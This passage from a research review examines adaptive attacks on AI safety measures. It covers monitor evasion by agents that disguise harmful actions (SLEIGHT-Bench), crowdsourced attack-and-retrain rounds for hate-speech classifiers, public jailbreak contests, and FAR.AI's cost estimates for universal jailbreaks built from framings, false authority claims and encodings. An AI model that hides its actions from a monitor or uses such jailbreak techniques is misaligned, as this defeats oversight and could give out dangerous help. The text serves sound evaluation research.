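Pramod and colleagues caution that the result concerns a constrained attack on a fixed set of transcripts and doesn't estimate how often a live attacker would succeed. A live attacker could try a different request, which might lead the agent to take different actions. In this test, the harmful actions stayed in the transcript, and a monitor that judged actions could see them however the agent described them. The attacking model had also written the original transcripts, so it may not have been good at finding wording that differed from its own.

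In a benchmark called SLEIGHT-Bench, by comparison, the agent itself is the adversary and its actions are designed to look innocent. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two tests differ in many ways, including the monitor and the threshold, but the agent's freedom to choose its actions probably explains much of the difference in results. A user who misuses an agent has less control over its actions than the agent does, but more than the attacker who could only reword a finished transcript. To measure what such a user could do, a tester would have to run the agent again after each change to the request.

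## Human attackers, repeated rounds and the cost of a successful evasion

Most adaptive tests attack a moderator that stays the same. In practice, operators retrain their moderators on the evasions they find, and attackers then look for new ones. Some tests repeat this cycle over several rounds. Others measure how many attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs to succeed, which gives an operator more information than knowing only that success is possible.

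### Rounds of attack and retraining

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write messages that a classifier of offensive language would misjudge. They did this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each, retraining the classifier on the new messages after each round. They also collected 3,000 messages from people who had no classifier to fool. The offensive messages from this group contained more words from a list of offensive terms, while those written to fool the classifier took more understanding of language to recognise.

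In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used the same method on a larger scale to build DynaHate. Over four months, 20 trained annotators wrote about 41,000 entries in four rounds, a little over half of them hateful. The team trained the first model on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 entries. Annotators tried to write hateful entries that the current model would miss and harmless ones that it would flag, and they saw its prediction immediately. After each round, the team trained a new model on data that included the new entries.

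The instructions changed each round. In the first round, annotators used their own ideas. In the second, they received a list of weaknesses that earlier research had found in hate speech detectors. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that turned a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse, and annotators wrote these without seeing the model's verdict. In the third round, annotators looked for real hateful content online and adapted it. In the fourth, each annotator concentrated on one target group and studied forums where people attack it.

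| Round | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged | All entries misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

The paper's text swaps the first two columns, but the numbers of hateful and harmless entries in round 1 fit the figures given here.

Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the models became harder to trick, but for hateful entries this is clearly true only of the first retraining. The miss rate then stayed at 30% to 35%, and the later overall improvement came entirely from harmless entries. One reason is that annotators wrote more implicit abuse, which the models often missed. It grew from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. If the mix of types had stayed the same as in round 2, the miss rates in rounds 3 and 4 would have been about 32% and 29%, which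 is still no real improvement.

The models did improve when tested on saved entries from each round. The next table gives their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries), multiplied by 100.

| Model trained on | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
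| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The last model did much better than the second on the same entries from round 2, yet annotators fooled it with hateful text about as often, because they had learned too. A steady evasion rate over several rounds can therefore mean that neither side is improving or that both are, and a tester needs the saved entries to tell which.

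Some of the later errors may also be disagreements about what counts as hate. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4.

Vidgen and colleagues also ran each model on HateCheck, where accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. The last model missed about 5% of HateCheck's hateful cases, while annotators who could see how it classified at least their original entries got 31.7% of their hateful entries past it. HateCheck was probably an unusually easy test for this model, because the list of weaknesses in round 2 resembled the ones HateCheck covers, and Vidgen worked on both projects. Retraining at first made the model worse on harmless text. The second model got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones.

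### Frozen and regenerated evasions

When Vidgen and colleagues trained their model on round 1 entries, its score on new entries from the same round doubled, from 44.8 to 90.2, even though about half of those new entries came from annotators whose work the model had never seen. The same training made no difference on round 4 entries and slightly lowered the score on round 3 entries. If the study had stopped after round 1, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

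Adding round 2 helped far more. This gain can't be attributed to repetition alone, because the second round also had better instructions and included the pairs of minimally edited texts. A model trained only on round 2 scored 74.9 on round 4 entries, while one trained only on round 4 scored 69.6. To separate the effects, the team would have needed a comparison group that wrote equally varied entries without trying to fool a model.

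There is also a general reason why training on a saved set of evasions can fail. In the notation used earlier, training against evasion means choosing the moderator's internal settings θ to minimise

E[max L(θ, x′) over all x′ in R(x, B)], for x drawn from D,

where L measures how wrong the moderator is about the rewrite x′. Which rewrite is worst depends on θ. If developers save the worst rewrites for the old settings and train on those alone, they reduce the error on a fixed list. The maximum can then move to a rewrite that isn't on the list.

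Suppose an attacker has five disguises that all get past a moderator. The developers collect examples of one and train the moderator until it blocks that disguise. The miss rate on their saved examples falls from 100% to zero, but the attacker switches to another disguise, so the worst-case miss rate is still 100%. If the developers collect new evasions after every update, the moderator will block all five disguises after five rounds, provided the attacker invents no more and the moderator doesn't forget the earlier ones. Forgetting is a real risk, since old tricks started to work again on the spam filters of Dalvi and colleagues. Dinan and colleagues guarded against it by training each new model on the data from all previous rounds.

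Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested training on regenerated attacks under controlled conditions, though not for content moderation. Their models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An attack could slightly change six numerical values, such as age and weekly working hours. During training, a program computed new attacks against the current model for each batch of records. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two income groups, under the strongest attack tested.

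| | Unaltered records | Attacked records |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary training | 76.5% | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression, regenerated attacks | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Small neural network, ordinary training | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Small neural network, regenerated attacks | 77.5% | 74.2% |

Under attack, the ordinary models lost 12 to 16 percentage points, while the models trained on attacks lost only 2 to 3 but were slightly less accurate on unaltered records. The protection also held when the final attack could change each value by three times as much as the training attack had.

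The comparison is with ordinary training, so it shows that training on regenerated attacks can work well, but not how much of the gain depends on regenerating them. Measuring that would require a third model trained on attacks saved from the start. The test attack also belonged to the same family as the training attack. When the input is a handful of numbers, a program can calculate which small changes do the most damage, but nobody can search all the rewrites of a text that way.

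For text, how useful regenerated attacks are depends on whether they resemble what people do. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on human attacks makes a system more robust to human attackers, while training on small synthetic changes, such as swapped words, does not. Human attacks are expensive to collect, so the team used a limited number of them to generate similar ones.

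*RADAR* (2026) describes a fake-news detector that learns from a language model instead. In each round, the language model writes new fake articles, the detector trains on them together with real ones, and the language model learns from an article that fooled the detector. A penalty stops the language model from drifting far from its original style. This probably keeps the articles readable, but it may also prevent the model from finding the odder disguises a person would try. EvoHarmBench's fine-tuning used ordinary posts, with no regenerated attacks, and barely helped against an adaptive attacker.

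### Open competitions

A small team of annotators soon runs short of ideas, so some testers invite the public to attack a system and offer prizes. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has run 19 such contests since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. Participants don't know which AI model they are attacking, so a model's reputation shouldn't affect how hard they try.

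Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives totals for a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Those totals also show that a single success rate can mislead. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke anything. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Some participants probably gave up after a few messages, and a person who has found one working attack can reuse it, but success was still clearly concentrated among a minority. The rate for a typical participant is therefore a poor guide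 to how often the most skilled ones succeed.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts every message, so an attack that needs ten messages to build up to its request can succeed on at most one message in ten. For a model that fails mainly in long conversations, the attack success rate per conversation would be much higher.

The contests supply attacks for the tracker, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026 with results for 78 models. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards measure the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, that chance was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Like Scale AI's leaderboard, these tests don't measure a separate moderator on its own.

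Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of its method. It also does paid evaluations for AI developers, but says that it funds the public tests itself and keeps full control over what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026). It designed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which has models in the rankings, though NVIDIA's Nemotron finished last in the November contest.

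Few serious attackers stop after one attempt, although single-attempt success rates are easy to compare across models. For prompt injection, the tracker counts success within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives attack success rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates for a single attack would be about 0.2% and 17%. This conversion is rough because the real attacks differ, but it shows how much the reported rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. iAfrica also reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, which a single-attempt rate would not reveal.

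### Time and money to a first success

A tester can keep going until an attack works and record the effort, instead of fixing the budget and counting successes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports such results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every leading model they tried. But for some models, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase that a success rate of 100% in both periods would not have shown.

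Effort also varied by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model may not be accurate for either. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The number of hours a successful attack takes depends heavily on the attacker. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, tried to make effort more comparable by automating the attack and pricing it. In July 2026 it published the results for four leading AI models, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

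The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly adapted from public sources. These combine in more than 100 million ways. For each model, a program tried 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The team wanted to find a *universal jailbreak*, which it defines as a combination that gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one field. The five fields, with 72 requests each, were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

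Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the program first tried each combination on eight requests per field. Combinations that succeeded on at least four moved on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these moved on to the full set.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per random find |
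|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

For the first two models, the average cost is the amount the team spent on the random search divided by the number of finds. The 63 finds on Grok imply a total of about $3,700. If each combination costs c to test and has a chance p of working, an attacker who tries them in random order will spend c/p on average to get the first success. On Grok, 63 in 1,000 combinations worked, so the attacker would test about 16 on average, compared with about 56 on Gemini.

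An expert would need far fewer attempts. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, 46% worked, compared with 1.8%. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any one model. The prices cover only what the developers charge for using the models, not the expert's time or the cost of building the toolkit. They also hold only if no developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

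The average is also limited because an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and 63 finds may include many variants of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which allows for near-duplicates and assumes the attacker stops at the first confirmed success. By this method, breaking Grok cost between $102 and $206 in four of the five fields, and breaking Gemini cost between $307 and $581. In biology, where the random search found nothing, the estimate for both was above $14,200. The two methods can give different results for where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber attacks as Grok's cheapest field, at $24. By the second method, cyber was the most expensive of the four fields in which the search found anything, perhaps because many of the finds were similar.

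### When the search finds nothing

The search used up its budget on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding an attack that worked. Statisticians call an observation like this *censored*. If a patient is still alive when a five-year medical study ends, the researchers know that the patient survived at least five years, but not how much longer they will live. Similarly, the tester knows only that the budget wasn't enough. Recording that budget as the amount needed to break the model would make the model look weaker than it is, and leaving the model out of an average would make the whole group look weaker.

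If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that do, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying this by the cost of testing each combination gives a lower bound on the average cost of finding one that works.

Timm and colleagues report 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. This overstates the result, because the calculation puts a lower bound on the average cost, and an individual attacker could spend less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, about 63% of attackers would find one before spending the average amount, and one in four would succeed within the first 100 tries.

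The $14,200 figure is also less certain than it looks. It is the same for both models and all five fields, although different models normally cost different amounts to use. It also stays the same whether the attacker tests every combination on all 103 requests or drops the bad ones after eight, even though dropping them early should save the most on a model where nearly everything fails. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who always runs the full test, the bound for one who screens first would be only about $1,100.

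FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap is therefore shaky, since it also compares this bound with average costs from a different method. By the second method, the median cost over the five fields was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. The ranking is much more secure, because if random combinations had worked as often on the other two models as on Gemini, the chance of finding none that worked in 1,000 would have been about one in 80 million.

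The lower bound applies only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them for every combination would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In Franco's study, an adaptive search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests. The results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for one attack that works on most requests in a field, while Franco counted each request separately, and an attacker with a single goal needs to succeed on only one request.

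The scoring could also explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and when people checked a sample, they found it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the judge missed a third of the harmful answers at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

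The judge probably erred mostly on borderline answers, so it would miss a smaller share of a strong attack's successes than this. The expert's combinations did produce ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber threats, where the judge missed only 11%. The missed answers matter less for the two strongest models. The reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and found no successful jailbreaks.

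Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, and they had been through thousands of hours of red teaming. OpenAI followed with several layers of protection for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI tested each system as a whole and can't say how much the classifiers contributed. Hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, like dollars spent without one, give only a lower bound on the effort needed, and how much they show depends on who did the red teaming.

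### What a result should state

A reader can't interpret a success rate or a cost without knowing who attacked, what they could see and when they had to stop. The table gives these details for three of the tests.

| | DynaHate, round 4 | Gray Swan's November 2026 contest | FAR.AI's July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Trained annotators | 4,508 members of the public | A program and one expert |
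| What they could see | The model's verdict, for half of the entries | The model's answers, but not its name | Nothing, because the attacks were fixed |
| Budget | About 10,000 entries | 5.7 million messages over 12 days | 1,500 combinations per model |
| Success | A verdict that differs from the human label | One break | Harmful answers to 75% of the requests in a field |
| Wrongly blocked harmless items | 23.7%, on items written to be difficult | Not in the contest totals | Not in the main results |

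In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public techniques, and 500 combinations chosen by one expert, on its study's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No combination got either model to give harmful answers to 75% of the requests in any of five fields. The attacks could not respond to the models' answers. Stating the result this way is less striking than giving a price of $14,200, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for the minimum that every attacker would have to spend.

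The exact version and date are essential because a new release can be worse than the one it replaces. Grok 4.5 had none of the biological weaknesses that the expert found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. Settings matter too. Timm and colleagues list how much reasoning each model could do before answering, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Developers can also change the filters around a model without changing its name, so a result from July may not hold in December.

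Results should also include how often the system refuses harmless requests, which FAR.AI's prices and Gray Swan's break rates don't cover. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a corresponding harmless one, and scores every model separately on harmful answers and on refusals of the harmless prompts. Its prompts are fixed, so it can't measure an attacker's effort, but testers could add paired harmless requests to a contest or a cost estimate. They would have to run the harmless requests and the attacks on the same version of the system, with the same settings and in the same week, because a developer who tightens a filter after an attack usually changes both scores.
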